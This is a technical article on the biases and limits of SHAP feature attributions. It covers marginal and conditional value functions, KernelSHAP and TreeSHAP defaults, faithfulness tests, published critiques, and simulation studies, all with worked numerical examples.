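# Biases and limitations of SHAP explanations, and how to limit their effect on evaluation

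## What SHAP computes and how explanations are tested

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each feature a number for how far it pushed the prediction up or down. A feature is one item of the input, such as a loan applicant's income or age. The best-known attribution method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They took its central rule from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley had worked out in 1953 how a group should divide what its members earn together. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, call Shapley values the de facto standard for feature attribution.

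A SHAP explanation is a sum. It starts from an average prediction, φ₀, and adds one SHAP value φᵢ for each of the d features until it reaches the model's prediction f(x) for the input x:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d

If a bank's model predicts a 10% risk of default on average and 25% for one applicant, that applicant's SHAP values add up to 15 percentage points. SHAP must still divide those 15 points among income, age, and the model's other features.

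### The Shapley formula

Sharing out the difference would be easy if every feature acted alone. In most models the effect of one feature depends on the others, so the formula looks at what a feature adds in every possible company:

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ), with the sum running over every S that leaves out feature i

S is a coalition, a subset of features that the calculation treats as known while the others are missing, and |S| is the number of features in it. The value function v gives the model's expected output when only the features in a coalition are known, so v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the change from learning feature i when S is already known. The factorials give the weight of each change, which is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random ordering of all the features. With three features, the empty coalition has weight 1/3,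 each of the two one-member coalitions has weight 1/6, and the coalition of both other features has weight 1/3. The SHAP value of feature i is therefore the average change in expected output when i becomes known, taken over all orderings.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only this division has three properties together. The values add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets a value of zero, and a feature's value does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes as much as before or more. The proof assumes that v is already defined, so it does not establish what the model's output should be when a feature is missing. The disputes over SHAP are largely about that output.

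### Filling in missing features

Few models accept an input with holes in it, so the value function has to put something there. Marginal SHAP takes the missing values from background data, usually a sample of training rows, and pays no regard to the known ones:

v(S) = E[ f(xₛ, X₋ₛ) ], with X₋ₛ from the background data

E stands for the average, xₛ for the known part of the input, and X₋ₛ for the values that a background row supplies for the rest. Conditional SHAP averages only over cases that agree with the input on the known features:

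v(S) = E[ f(X) | Xₛ = xₛ ]

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) call the conditional form "observational". They call the marginal form "interventional" because it breaks the dependence between known and missing features, as an experimenter would.

A model small enough to work by hand shows the difference. Let f = x₁·x₂, let the input be (4, 3), and let the background be the single row (2, 1). With nothing known the output is 2·1 = 2. With only x₁ known it is 4·1 = 4, with only x₂ known 2·3 = 6, and with both known 12. There are two orders of arrival, each with weight ½:

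φ₁ = ½ × (4 − 2) + ½ × (12 − 6) = 4

φ₂ = ½ × (6 − 2) + ½ × (12 − 4) = 6

Together they make 10, which is the distance from 2 to 12. (The background row (0, 0) would give 6 and 6 for the same model and the same input.)

Conditional SHAP depends on which values occur together, so a single row is not enough for it to differ in any interesting way. Suppose the data consist of two equally common rows, (2, 1) and (4, 3). If x₁ is 4, then x₂ must be 3, and vice versa.

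| Value function | Nothing known | Only x₁ known | Only x₂ known | Both known | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, background row (2, 1) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 4 | 6 |
| Marginal, both rows | 7 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| Conditional, both rows | 7 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

With both rows as background, marginal SHAP has to run the model on (4, 1) and (2, 3), which are off-manifold inputs, meaning combinations that never occur in the data. Conditional SHAP avoids these inputs, but it can't distinguish the two features, because the value of either one determines the value of the other. All six SHAP values in the table are exact.

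Lundberg and Lee's original SHAP paper uses both forms. It defines SHAP values by the conditional expectation, then assumes that the features are independent to make the computation feasible, which turns the conditional expectation into the marginal one. The two agree if the features really are independent. If the model is also roughly linear, the paper allows each missing feature to be replaced with its average value. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues list other ways to replace missing features, including a fixed reference value, values drawn uniformly from a range, and background rows restricted to those with a particular model output. Each method defines a different v and so can give a different SHAP value.

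### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

Thirty features form more than a billion coalitions, too many to evaluate one by one for a model of unknown form. KernelSHAP, which works with any model, takes a sample of coalitions, computes v for each by filling in missing features from the background data, and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. The weight of a coalition is

π(S) = (d − 1) / ( C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) )

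where C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. With four features, a coalition of one or three has weight 1/4 and a pair 1/8, so the regression attends most to what a feature does nearly alone or nearly last. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, and with the constraint that the values sum correctly, the coefficients of the full regression are the Shapley values. What KernelSHAP estimates in its usual form is thus the marginal SHAP value for the background data that the user supplies.

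The documentation of SHAP, the Python library, gives the default number of model evaluations per explanation as 2,048 plus twice the number of features, or 2,108 for thirty features. It also lists a default, in place since version 0.47, by which KernelSHAP first selects ten top features and estimates values for those. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) date that version to 5 March 2025. Rerunning an older analysis after an upgrade can therefore change the results even if the model and data are the same. With few features, no sampling is necessary. The manual page of an R package, kernelshap's *Kernel SHAP*, describes its results for up to eight features as "exact regarding the selected background data", so they still depend on which background data are selected.

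TreeSHAP computes exact SHAP values quickly for models made of decision trees by using the trees' structure. It has two settings. The interventional setting uses background data to compute marginal SHAP. The tree-path-dependent setting works without background data. Where a tree splits on a known feature, it follows the branch that the input would take. Where a tree splits on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training rows that went down each. Those counts reflect only the splits higher up in the same tree, so this setting captures only some of the correlation between features, and its values generally lie between the marginal and conditional ones.

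According to its documentation, SHAP defaults to "auto", which selects the interventional setting if the user passes the seemingly optional background data and the tree-path-dependent setting if not. The "auto" option dates from version 0.47, but in 2022 *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* had already described the interventional algorithm as the one that runs whenever practitioners supply a reference dataset. Another Python library, shapiq, defaults to the path-dependent mode. Two analysts using default settings can therefore both report "TreeSHAP values" for the same model but have computed different quantities.

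### How to test an explanation

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model does, whether or not people find it convincing. The early evidence for SHAP mixed the two. Lundberg and Lee gave volunteers a sickness score that was 5 for a patient with only fever or only cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither, and asked them to divide the credit for a score of 2. SHAP came closer to the volunteers' answers than two rival methods did. This is evidence of how people prefer to divide credit under a rule they already understand, and it would apply to a neural network only if the network were as easy to understand. Lundberg and Lee also hid the pixels that each method identified as distinguishing an 8 from a 3, and measured how much the network's output changed. This experiment is closer to what researchers now call a faithfulness test.

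The common tests all change the input and measure the effect on the prediction. In the deletion test, the evaluator ranks the features by claimed importance, replaces them one at a time with a removal value (often called the baseline), and records the prediction after each step. If the ranking is good, the prediction falls early and the area under the prediction curve is small. The insertion test starts with every feature at its removal value and restores the features in order of importance, so a good ranking makes the prediction rise early. In one variant, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues track the model's uncertainty instead of its prediction, so a good ranking makes the uncertainty rise quickly under deletion.

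Two further tests use the size of the attributions as well as their order. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, collect the formulas for these and many others. Faithfulness correlation takes many coalitions S of one size and correlates the total attribution of each with the drop in the prediction when its features are removed:

corr over S of ( Σ φᵢ for i in S , f(x) − f(x with S removed) )

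A value near 1 means that groups with more credit have more effect. Infidelity asks for a match in amount, and lower is better:

E[ ( (x − x′)·a − (f(x) − f(x′)) )² ]

Here x′ is a randomly altered copy of the input and a is the list of attribution scores. The formula multiplies each score by the change in its feature, so the scores must be per unit of the feature. A SHAP value is in units of the prediction, so for a removal test the evaluator must first divide it by the difference between the feature's value and the removal value.

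The product model above shows how the deletion test depends on the removal values. Its SHAP values with background (2, 1) were 4 for x₁ and 6 for x₂, so deletion starts with x₂. If the removal values are also (2, 1), the prediction falls from 12 to 4 to 2. The opposite order gives 12, 6, 2, which is a slower fall, so the SHAP ranking scores better. If the removal value for x₁ is 0 instead of 2, the opposite order scores better, because removing x₁ first takes the prediction straight to 0. Subhash and colleagues stress this dependence and call the choice of baseline an important parameter of the metric.

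Exact SHAP values can score worse on infidelity than other values, even when the test and the explanation use the same background. Suppose the altered copies of the input lack x₁, x₂ or both, equally often, again with (2, 1) as the removal values. The prediction drops by 6, 8 and 10, while the SHAP values account for 4, 6 and 10, so the average squared error is about 2.7. No pair of values could bring the error to zero, because 6 and 8 do not add up to 10, but 4⅔ and 6⅔ would reduce it to about 1.8. When features interact, one number per feature cannot match the effect of every removal, and SHAP distributes the resulting error differently from the values that minimize infidelity.

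### Three things called bias

Writers on SHAP use the word "bias" for problems that have little to do with one another and need different remedies.

One problem is estimation error. Once the model, input, value function and background data are fixed, each feature has a single correct SHAP value, but a program that samples coalitions may not compute it exactly. Part of the error is random and differs from run to run, and part can be systematic, as when KernelSHAP keeps only ten features of a model that uses thirty. Statisticians would call only the systematic part "bias". More computation or a better algorithm reduces estimation error, and can eliminate it for small or tree-based models.

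Proxy credit is credit given to a feature that the model does not use but that correlates with one it does use. It can occur even when SHAP values are computed exactly. With the two data rows from before, consider the model f = x₁, which ignores x₂. For the input (4, 3), marginal SHAP gives x₁ a value of 1 and x₂ a value of 0. Conditional SHAP gives each 0.5, because knowing x₂ reveals x₁. Chen and colleagues show the same effect with health-survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, then computed the importance of body mass index, which was not an input to the model. Marginal SHAP gave body mass index no credit, while conditional SHAP gave it some and reduced the credit given to the other features.

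Someone checking which inputs a model uses will consider that a fault. But Chen and colleagues suggest it could be useful in fairness audits, where a model may rely on an excluded attribute such as ethnicity through features correlated with it. They acknowledge that a simple correlation analysis can also find such proxies.

In the remaining sense, the SHAP value is correct but does not measure what the reader wanted to know. Chen and colleagues contrast a rejected loan applicant, who wants to know what in the bank's model led to the refusal, with a biologist who ranks genes for further experiments and wants to learn about the disease rather than the model. They recommend marginal SHAP for the applicant and conditional SHAP for the biologist, and report an experiment supporting each choice. The loan experiment is weaker support than it looks. It set each applicant's top-ranked features to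 their averages and measured how far the predicted risk fell, but in a linear model a feature's marginal SHAP value is by definition the amount by which that operation changes the output. The distinction between the applicant's question and the biologist's does not depend on the experiment, however. The reverse of proxy credit can also occur, when a reader who wants to know how a model treats realistic cases gets a marginal SHAP value that rests largely on off-manifold inputs.

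The software does not always make clear which of these problems is present. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats the background distribution as part of what SHAP estimates. On this view, using 100 random training rows to represent the whole training set introduces an estimation error, which more rows would reduce. Condensing the training set into K-means cluster centres, as the library's documentation suggests for larger problems, instead produces a different SHAP value, and running KernelSHAP for longer only brings the result closer to that value.

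## What proofs show about correlated features

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) proves that marginal and conditional SHAP give the same values when features are independent. If features are correlated, the two methods can give the same feature values with different signs, even in a very small model.

Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so the second feature has no effect on the output. Both features follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and have a correlation of 0.8. The input is (2, 1.5). The expected value of one feature given the other is the correlation times the known value, so if we know only that x₂ = 1.5, we expect x₁ to be 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2.

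| Value function | Nothing known | Only x₁ known | Only x₂ known | Both known | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, any correlation | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Conditional, correlation 0.8 | 0 | 2 | 1.2 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Conditional, correlation −0.8 | 0 | 2 | −1.2 | 2 | 2.6 | −0.6 |

The conditional values for correlation 0.8 come from the usual average over two orders of arrival:

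φ₁ = ½ × (2 − 0) + ½ × (2 − 1.2) = 1.4

φ₂ = ½ × (1.2 − 0) + ½ × (2 − 2) = 0.6

Conditional SHAP gives x₂, a proxy feature, almost a third of the credit. If the correlation changes to −0.8, its credit becomes −0.6, even though the model and the input stay the same.

### Four lemmas

In *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026), Mohseni, Raff and Gaur prove four lemmas, one about marginal SHAP and three about conditional SHAP. They wrote for analysts who use SHAP to check malware detectors, and ran experiments on such detectors, but the proofs use nothing specific to malware.

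The lemma about marginal SHAP shows that if the known and missing features are dependent at all, the method runs the model on inputs whose distribution differs from that of the real data. Marginal SHAP takes the known features from one case and the missing features from another, drawn independently, so the mixed rows follow the product of the two groups' separate distributions. The mutual information between the groups measures how far their real joint distribution is from that product, and it is zero only if the groups are independent.

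In the example, real cases with x₁ = 2 have x₂ values around 1.6, and 95% of these values lie between about 0.4 and 2.8. Marginal SHAP draws x₂ from its overall distribution, which is centred on 0, and about two thirds of the draws fall outside that range.

The proof by Mohseni and colleagues doesn't establish their conclusion that marginal SHAP tests the detector on combinations that no real program file would have. The proof applies equally to a correlation of 0.1, where hardly any row that mixes values from different rows would look unusual, and with normal distributions no combination is strictly impossible. Combinations are impossible only when a strict rule links the features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an engineered feature x₃ = x₁·x₂, where nearly every replacement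 value for x₃ contradicts the other two. In a loan example from *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026), KernelSHAP combines the age 35 with the life stage "older", and ruling out such combinations makes age the top-ranked feature instead of life stage.

The lemma also doesn't show that off-manifold inputs distort the explanation. For f = x₁ they don't, because the output is x₁ off the manifold too. But suppose the model adds 100 to its output whenever x₁ and x₂ differ by more than 3. Real data meet that condition about twice in a million cases, so no ordinary test set would distinguish the new model from the old one, but marginal SHAP often creates inputs that meet it. With x₁ = 2 known, 16% of the draws for x₂ trigger the extra 100, and the expected output is 17.9 instead of 2. With x₂ = 1.5 known, it is 6.7 instead of 0. The SHAP values for the same input change from (2, 0) to about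 (6.6, −4.6), while the conditional values stay at (1.4, 0.6) to two decimal places.

A serious objection to marginal SHAP is that it can evaluate a model on unrealistic inputs. Kumar and colleagues argue that a model has learned little about regions without training data, so its output there is a poor guide to its output on realistic cases. They also cite an attack that exploits this weakness. The attackers built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the inputs that KernelSHAP generates, so that the explanations look fair.

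The next lemma concerns redundant features under conditional SHAP. Suppose there are m features, each of which determines all the others, and the model uses only one of them. Whichever feature arrives first in an ordering reveals the rest. It therefore gets the whole difference between the prediction and the average prediction, and later arrivals get nothing. Each feature arrives first in 1/m of the orderings, so each receives

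φ = ( f(x) − E[ f(X) ] ) / m

including the m − 1 that the model doesn't use. If x₂ in the example were an exact copy of x₁, the values would be 1 and 1. With four copies, x₁ and each copy would get 0.4.

The copies' values still add up to 2, so a reader who knew which features were redundant could recover the total. Adding up the copies is less reliable when the model has other features. Kumar and colleagues compare a model on features A and B with an equivalent model on A, B and an exact copy of B. In general, A's SHAP value changes too, and the values of B and its copy do not add up to what B had alone. In the earlier product model, f = x₁·x₂, with input (4, 3) and independent features that average 2 and 1, the SHAP values are again 4 and 6. When a copy of x₂ is added, conditional SHAP gives 4⅔ to x₁ and 2⅔ each to x₂ and its copy. The pair's total is 5⅓, down from the 6 that x₂ had alone,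 because x₁ adds more when x₂ is known, and x₁ now comes after x₂ or its copy in two thirds of the orderings instead of half. (If the model were a sum and x₁ were independent of the pair, x₁'s value would not change.) Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same function could then disagree because only one of them counts a redundant feature.

Too little data can produce the same equal split even when no features are redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi consider estimating a conditional expectation by averaging the model's output over the training rows that match the known features. If every value in the input is unique in the training data, any single known feature matches only the input's own row, and all features get equal credit regardless of the model. Exact matches are rare with continuous measurements, so any usable version of conditional SHAP has to treat nearby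 rows as matches or assume a form for the distribution, and the attributions depend on how it does so.

A proxy need not be an exact copy to receive credit. Let the model be f(b, r) = g(b), with r unused. If r arrives second, b is already known and r adds nothing. If r arrives first, the expected output moves from its overall average to its average among cases with that value of r. Hence

φ_r = ½ × ( E[ g(B) | R = r ] − E[ g(B) ] )

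For the running example this is ½ × (1.2 − 0) = 0.6. The proxy gets credit only when its particular value shifts the expected output. At x₂ = 0 it gets none, even though knowing x₂ still reduces the standard deviation of x₁ from 1 to 0.6. This condition is narrower than the one Mohseni and colleagues describe when they introduce the lemma, where they say the effect occurs "whenever" the unused feature is statistically informative about a used one.

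The last lemma follows from the same formula. The proxy's sign is the sign of that shift, which depends on the data, so two datasets can give opposite signs for the same model. The input (2, 1.5) is a slightly unfair illustration, since it would be an extreme outlier in data with a correlation of −0.8. But the proxy's value depends only on x₂, so the input (−1, 1.5), which is ordinary in such data, also gives x₂ a credit of −0.6.

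All three results assume the exact conditional distribution, so they don't necessarily apply to every SHAP value that software computes. The important exception is tree-path-dependent TreeSHAP, which Kumar and colleagues note gives a value of zero to any feature that no tree uses, because the trees contain no information about that feature's distribution. If a tree model splits only on x₁, this method would give x₂ a value of zero however strongly the two features are correlated.

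### The dispute over the value function

Lundberg and Lee treated marginal SHAP as a workable approximation to conditional SHAP, and other researchers tried to improve the approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that marginal SHAP was itself the right quantity, and that better estimates of the conditional expectation would make SHAP worse.

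Their argument is causal, and it depends on separating a property of a person from the number that a program receives. An applicant's real income may have a complicated causal relationship with age and education. The income field in a bank's software has a simple relationship with the software's output, namely that it is one of the causes. To find out what the field does, one sets it to a value and leaves the other fields to vary as they normally would. In the notation of Judea Pearl, who distinguished setting a variable from merely observing it, this gives

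E[ Y | do(Xₛ = xₛ) ] = E[ f(xₛ, X₋ₛ) ]

where Y is the program's output. The right-hand side is the value function of marginal SHAP. No knowledge of causal relations among the real features is necessary, because the only causal claim is that inputs cause outputs.

The dummy axiom, one of the axioms behind Shapley values, requires that a player who contributes nothing gets nothing. Janzing and colleagues also explain why proxy credit only seems to contradict this axiom. The axiom applies to the value function v, and under conditional SHAP, learning x₂ changes v. x₂ therefore counts as a contributing player in the game, even though the model doesn't use it.

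Sundararajan and Najmi reached the same diagnosis by restating the axioms as requirements on the model. Conditional SHAP fails the dummy axiom in that form, and it also fails demand monotonicity, which requires that a feature's credit not fall as the feature rises if the model's output never falls. Their example is f = 100·x₁ + x₂ with three equally common rows, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising x₂ from 0 to 1 while x₁ stays at 1 increases the output by 1 but lowers x₂'s conditional SHAP value from about 16.1 to −7.9. This happens because x₂ = 0 occurs only with x₁ = 1, so it is evidence of a high output. A reader could easily conclude from the negative value that raising x₂ lowers the model's output.

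Their third criticism, that conditional SHAP isn't linear, holds only when the list of features changes between explanations. Linearity means that the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi explain the model y² with y as the only feature, the model x with x as the only feature, and the model x + y² with both. For the input (5, 5) in their data, y gets 22.5 in the first explanation, nothing in the second, and 13.25 in the third, so the attributions don't add up. If all three explanations include both features, y gets 11.25, 2 and 13.25, and linearity holds. This is true in general for a fixed list of features, because the conditional expectation of a sum is the sum of the conditional expectations. But someone who explains each part of an ensemble using only that part's features can still get attributions that don't add up to those for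 the whole ensemble.

Sundararajan and Najmi recommend taking all the missing values from a single reference input instead of a distribution. They prove that, apart from minor technical conditions, this is the only method that satisfies dummy, linearity, demand monotonicity, symmetry and one further axiom, under which a feature's units make no difference. Marginal SHAP averages this method's results, using each background row in turn as the reference, and the average always satisfies the first three axioms.

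They also correct Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem, which relied on three properties and left out symmetry, the requirement that interchangeable features get equal credit. Take f = x₁·x₂·x₃ with independent features that are almost always 0, and the input (1, 1, 1). SHAP gives each feature about a third of the credit. A method that always adds the features in the order 1, 2, 3 also satisfies the three properties, but it gives nearly all the credit to the third feature. The Shapley division is unique only if symmetry is also required.

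The two papers that favour marginal values disagree about symmetry. Let f = x₁ + x₂, where the features are independent and each is either 1 or 2. The value 2 has probability p for x₁ and q for x₂. At the input (2, 2), the SHAP values are 1 − p and 1 − q. Sundararajan and Najmi count the difference as a violation of symmetry, since the model treats the two features alike and they have the same value. Janzing and colleagues reply that the value farther from its average does more to explain why the output is above average. Their reply is convincing if the reader wants to know why the output differs from the average, but the reader has to know that this is what SHAP explains.

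Conditional SHAP has advantages too. It almost entirely avoids the problem of the extra 100, because it averages only over cases that the data could contain. It also suits the fairness audits that Chen and colleagues have in mind. In redlining, which Kumar and colleagues call the classic case, lenders discriminate by race without recording it, by treating neighbourhoods differently. A value of zero for race would correctly show that the model doesn't read race as a field, but it would mislead an auditor who asks whether information about race reached the decision.

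Kumar and colleagues endorse neither form and call the choice between them a "catch-22". Marginal SHAP evaluates the model on off-manifold inputs. Conditional SHAP needs a model of how the features depend on one another, in principle with a separate distribution for each of the 2^d coalitions. It also requires someone to decide which features to include. They conclude that Shapley values are unsuitable as a general solution to feature importance.

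Chen and colleagues reply that having two value functions is a defect only if there is a single question to answer. They think the dummy axiom suits their example of a rejected loan applicant but not their example of a biologist, because two equally accurate models could use different genes from the same correlated group.

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) answers the axiomatic objection more directly by stating the axioms for the model and the data density together. Under these axioms, a feature must get zero credit if neither the model's output nor the density changes with it. In the running example, the density depends on x₂, so a credit of 0.6 is consistent with the axioms, but that doesn't make it useful to someone who wants to know about the model alone.

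Chen and colleagues are right that the question should determine the value function, but choosing well does not remove the problems that Kumar and colleagues identified. The loan applicant who correctly asks for marginal SHAP may still get an answer that depends on how the model extrapolates, and the biologist still has to estimate a conditional distribution and choose a list of genes. The SHAP value can also fail to answer the question asked. Learning that x₂ = 1.5 shifts the expected output by 1.2 if nothing else is known, and by 0 if x₁ is already known. The conditional SHAP value of 0.6 is the average of these two answers, and it's hard to name a practical question that it answers directly.

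### Failures that remain when features are independent

All four lemmas require dependent features, but SHAP has other problems even when features are independent. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies d independent features, each with an average of zero. The expected output is zero until every feature is known, so only the last feature added changes it, and each feature gets f(x)/d. With two features, the inputs (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) both give SHAP values of ½ and ½. One defence of this result is that both features are equally necessary, since replacing either with its average would make the output zero. But the SHAP values don't show that, in the second input, one feature is very large and the other very small.

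Another of their examples uses a single feature. Let f = 2 − (x − 1)² with x standard normal. The average output is 0 and the output at x = 1 is 2, so x has a SHAP value of 2. The score is at its maximum at x = 1, so any change in x would lower it, but a person who wants a higher score might take the positive SHAP value as a reason to increase x. The linear model f = 2x has the same average, output at x = 1 and SHAP value, but increasing x raises its score. Nobody could tell the two models apart from the SHAP value alone, however much computation or data went into it.

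In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) go further and claim that exact SHAP values mislead about which features matter at all. They assume that every feature is either 0 or 1 and that all combinations are equally likely, which makes the features independent. They use a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the model's output, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is irreducible if removing any feature from it loses that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one irreducible sufficient set.

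The simplest example has three features. If x₁ is 1, the output is x₂, and if x₁ is 0, the output is x₃. For the input (1, 0, 1), the output is 0, and fixing x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 guarantees that output. {x₁, x₂} is the only irreducible sufficient set, so x₃ is irrelevant, but its SHAP value is ⅛. For the input (1, 1, 1), the output is 1, and the irreducible sufficient sets are {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃}. x₁ is relevant because it belongs to one of them, but its SHAP value is 0.

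In the first case, x₃ has a positive value because learning x₃ = 1 raises the expected output when x₁ is unknown and might be 0. Once x₁ = 1 is known, x₃ adds nothing. In the second case, x₁ has a value of zero because learning it raises the expected output by ¼ if x₂ is already known and lowers it by ¼ if x₃ is, and the two effects cancel. Huang and Marques-Silva also found functions of four features in which an irrelevant feature has a nonzero value while a relevant one has zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the result to Boolean functions of any number of variables, where an irrelevant feature can rank above a relevant one.

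How damaging this is depends on the standard of relevance. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) draws the strong conclusion that SHAP is "fundamentally flawed" because it takes into account coalitions that an explanation should ignore. A defender of SHAP can answer that sufficient sets explain what guarantees this output, while SHAP explains how the output came to differ from an average of ½, and that x₃ does affect the outputs in that average. This defence works for someone who wants to divide up the difference, but not for someone who takes the ⅛ as a sign that changing x₃ would alter this prediction. People who use feature rankings to find the cause of a decision may well read it that way.

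Huang and Marques-Silva also give a reason to doubt that a better value function would solve the problem and keep SHAP values fast to compute. Fast algorithms compute exact SHAP values for a class of Boolean circuits that includes binary decision trees. For this class as a whole, deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. If some revised SHAP value were zero for exactly the irrelevant features, computing it would decide relevance. A fast method for computing the revised values would therefore imply P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

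### Possibility and frequency

Most of these results prove that SHAP can mislead in a particular way. One example is enough to prove this, and the author can choose its model, data distribution and input, so the proof doesn't show how often analysts will be misled. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves for future work the question of how functions with these failures are distributed.

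There are 256 Boolean functions of three variables and 65,536 of four, few enough for Huang and Marques-Silva to search systematically. But counting the functions would not settle the matter for practice, because a count gives every function the same weight, including many that no one would fit to data. Trained models are a small and unusual selection from the possible functions, and real datasets seldom contain every combination of values equally often.

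The proofs also don't distinguish large effects from small ones. In the running example, the proxy's credit is half the correlation times x₂. It is 0.6 at a correlation of 0.8 and 0.075 at a correlation of 0.1, and the lemma covers both because it proves only that the credit is not zero. Whether the effect changes a ranking has to be measured, because it depends on the strength of the correlations in a particular dataset and on the size of the other features' values. For marginal SHAP it depends on how the model behaves away from its training data, which also has to be measured.

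For every model, dataset and input, exact marginal SHAP gives no credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. A nonzero exact value therefore means that the feature affects the output somewhere, though possibly only on off-manifold inputs, as x₂ does in the model with the extra 100. But a feature that the model uses can have a value of zero. In Huang and Marques-Silva's function, x₁ decides which of the other two features becomes the output, yet its SHAP value is 0 at the input (1, 1, 1).

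## What simulations with known answers show

To measure how far correlation distorts an explanation, researchers need a correct attribution to compare it with, which ordinary data doesn't provide. They can get one from a simulation, in which they choose a function, generate inputs, compute the outputs, and train a model on both. If the function is a sum with one term per feature, each feature's share of an output is the value of its term. Researchers can then compare the trained model's SHAP values with these shares.

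Even with a sum, the researcher has to decide where to measure from. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, simulate the outcome

Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ + noise

where X₂ has an average of 2. In a case with X₂ = 2.5, the contribution of X₂ is 2.5 measured from zero and 0.5 measured from its average. Neither figure is wrong. But SHAP with ordinary background data measures from the average, so exact SHAP values would look inaccurate beside a reference answer that measures from zero.

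When features are correlated, the reference answer also depends on the choice of value function. Using a function's terms as the reference answer assumes the marginal value function. In the earlier example f = x₁, with input (2, 1.5) and a correlation of 0.8, the function's terms and marginal SHAP both give (2, 0), while conditional SHAP gives (1.4, 0.6). Comparing the conditional values with the terms would therefore show an error of 0.6 on each feature, even though the conditional values are calculated exactly.

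### Correlated grid cells

Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) ran a large simulation of this kind in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*. Their inputs were artificial maps of sea-surface temperature anomalies (departures from the normal temperature) with 460 ocean cells, drawn from a multivariate normal distribution whose correlations came from real measurements. Each cell had its own randomly generated function, made of straight-line segments, and the target was the sum of the 460 outputs. The reference answer for each cell was its function's output relative to a baseline of zero, which was also the cell's average value.

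To vary the correlation, they mixed the real correlation matrix with one in which every correlation is 1, using nine weights from 0.1 to 0.9 to get nine levels. Each step started from the previous mixture, so the correlations rise quickly. By the published formula, two cells that are uncorrelated in the real data have a correlation of 0.1 at the first level, 0.85 at the fifth, 0.94 at the sixth, and more than 0.999 at the ninth. At each level, they trained ten networks on each of four dataset sizes (1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and one million maps), or 360 networks in all. The ten networks in each group differed only in their random starting weights.

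They then explained 100 held-out maps per network with KernelSHAP and calculated the correlation between each set of SHAP values and the reference answer. As the cells became more correlated, average agreement did not fall, but the spread grew. With 1,000 training maps, the average even rose at first, perhaps because strongly correlated maps are simpler to learn from. For Input × Gradient, a simpler attribution method they also tested, the spread widened sharply at the sixth level. From that level on, more explanations agreed poorly with the reference answer than at most of the lower levels, even though the average was higher. They report very similar results for SHAP, and show the spread in plots rather than as standard deviations. With a million training maps, agreement was close to perfect at every level.

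The spread could have come from the networks or from SHAP. Suppose two cells are exact copies and the target is the value of the first. A network might learn f = x₁, f = x₂ or f = ½x₁ + ½x₂, all of which would give the same predictions on any test set. If both cells have a value of 2 and an average of 0, marginal SHAP gives (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) respectively. Each explanation is correct for its own network, but only (2, 0) matches the reference answer.

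Krell and colleagues conclude that differences of this sort between networks caused most of the spread, and that SHAP described each network fairly accurately. Two of their arguments are weaker than they look. The first is that faithfulness scores hardly changed as correlation increased. But one score comes from setting 50 random cells to zero and the other from altering cells one at a time, so both rely on off-manifold inputs, as KernelSHAP does, and can't rule out a distortion that affects the scores and the explanations alike. The second is that summing the SHAP values within a block of cells gave nearly the same result as running SHAP on the block as a single feature. These two results are equal for any additive model, however strong the correlation, so the finding mainly shows that the networks were close to additive.

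The million-map result is better evidence. KernelSHAP faced the same correlations and the same kind of artificial inputs there, and the spread almost disappeared. Correlation alone was therefore not enough to make KernelSHAP inaccurate, and the networks trained on fewer maps must have learned something other than the intended function. (The simulated targets contain no noise, which makes the right cells much easier to find than they would be with real measurements.)

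In the example with two copies, the attributions also depend on the value function. Conditional SHAP gives (1, 1) for all three networks because they make the same prediction for every realistic input. Marginal SHAP gives them different attributions only because it runs them on inputs where the two copies differ. Krell and colleagues did not test conditional SHAP, so part of the spread they measured may be specific to marginal SHAP.

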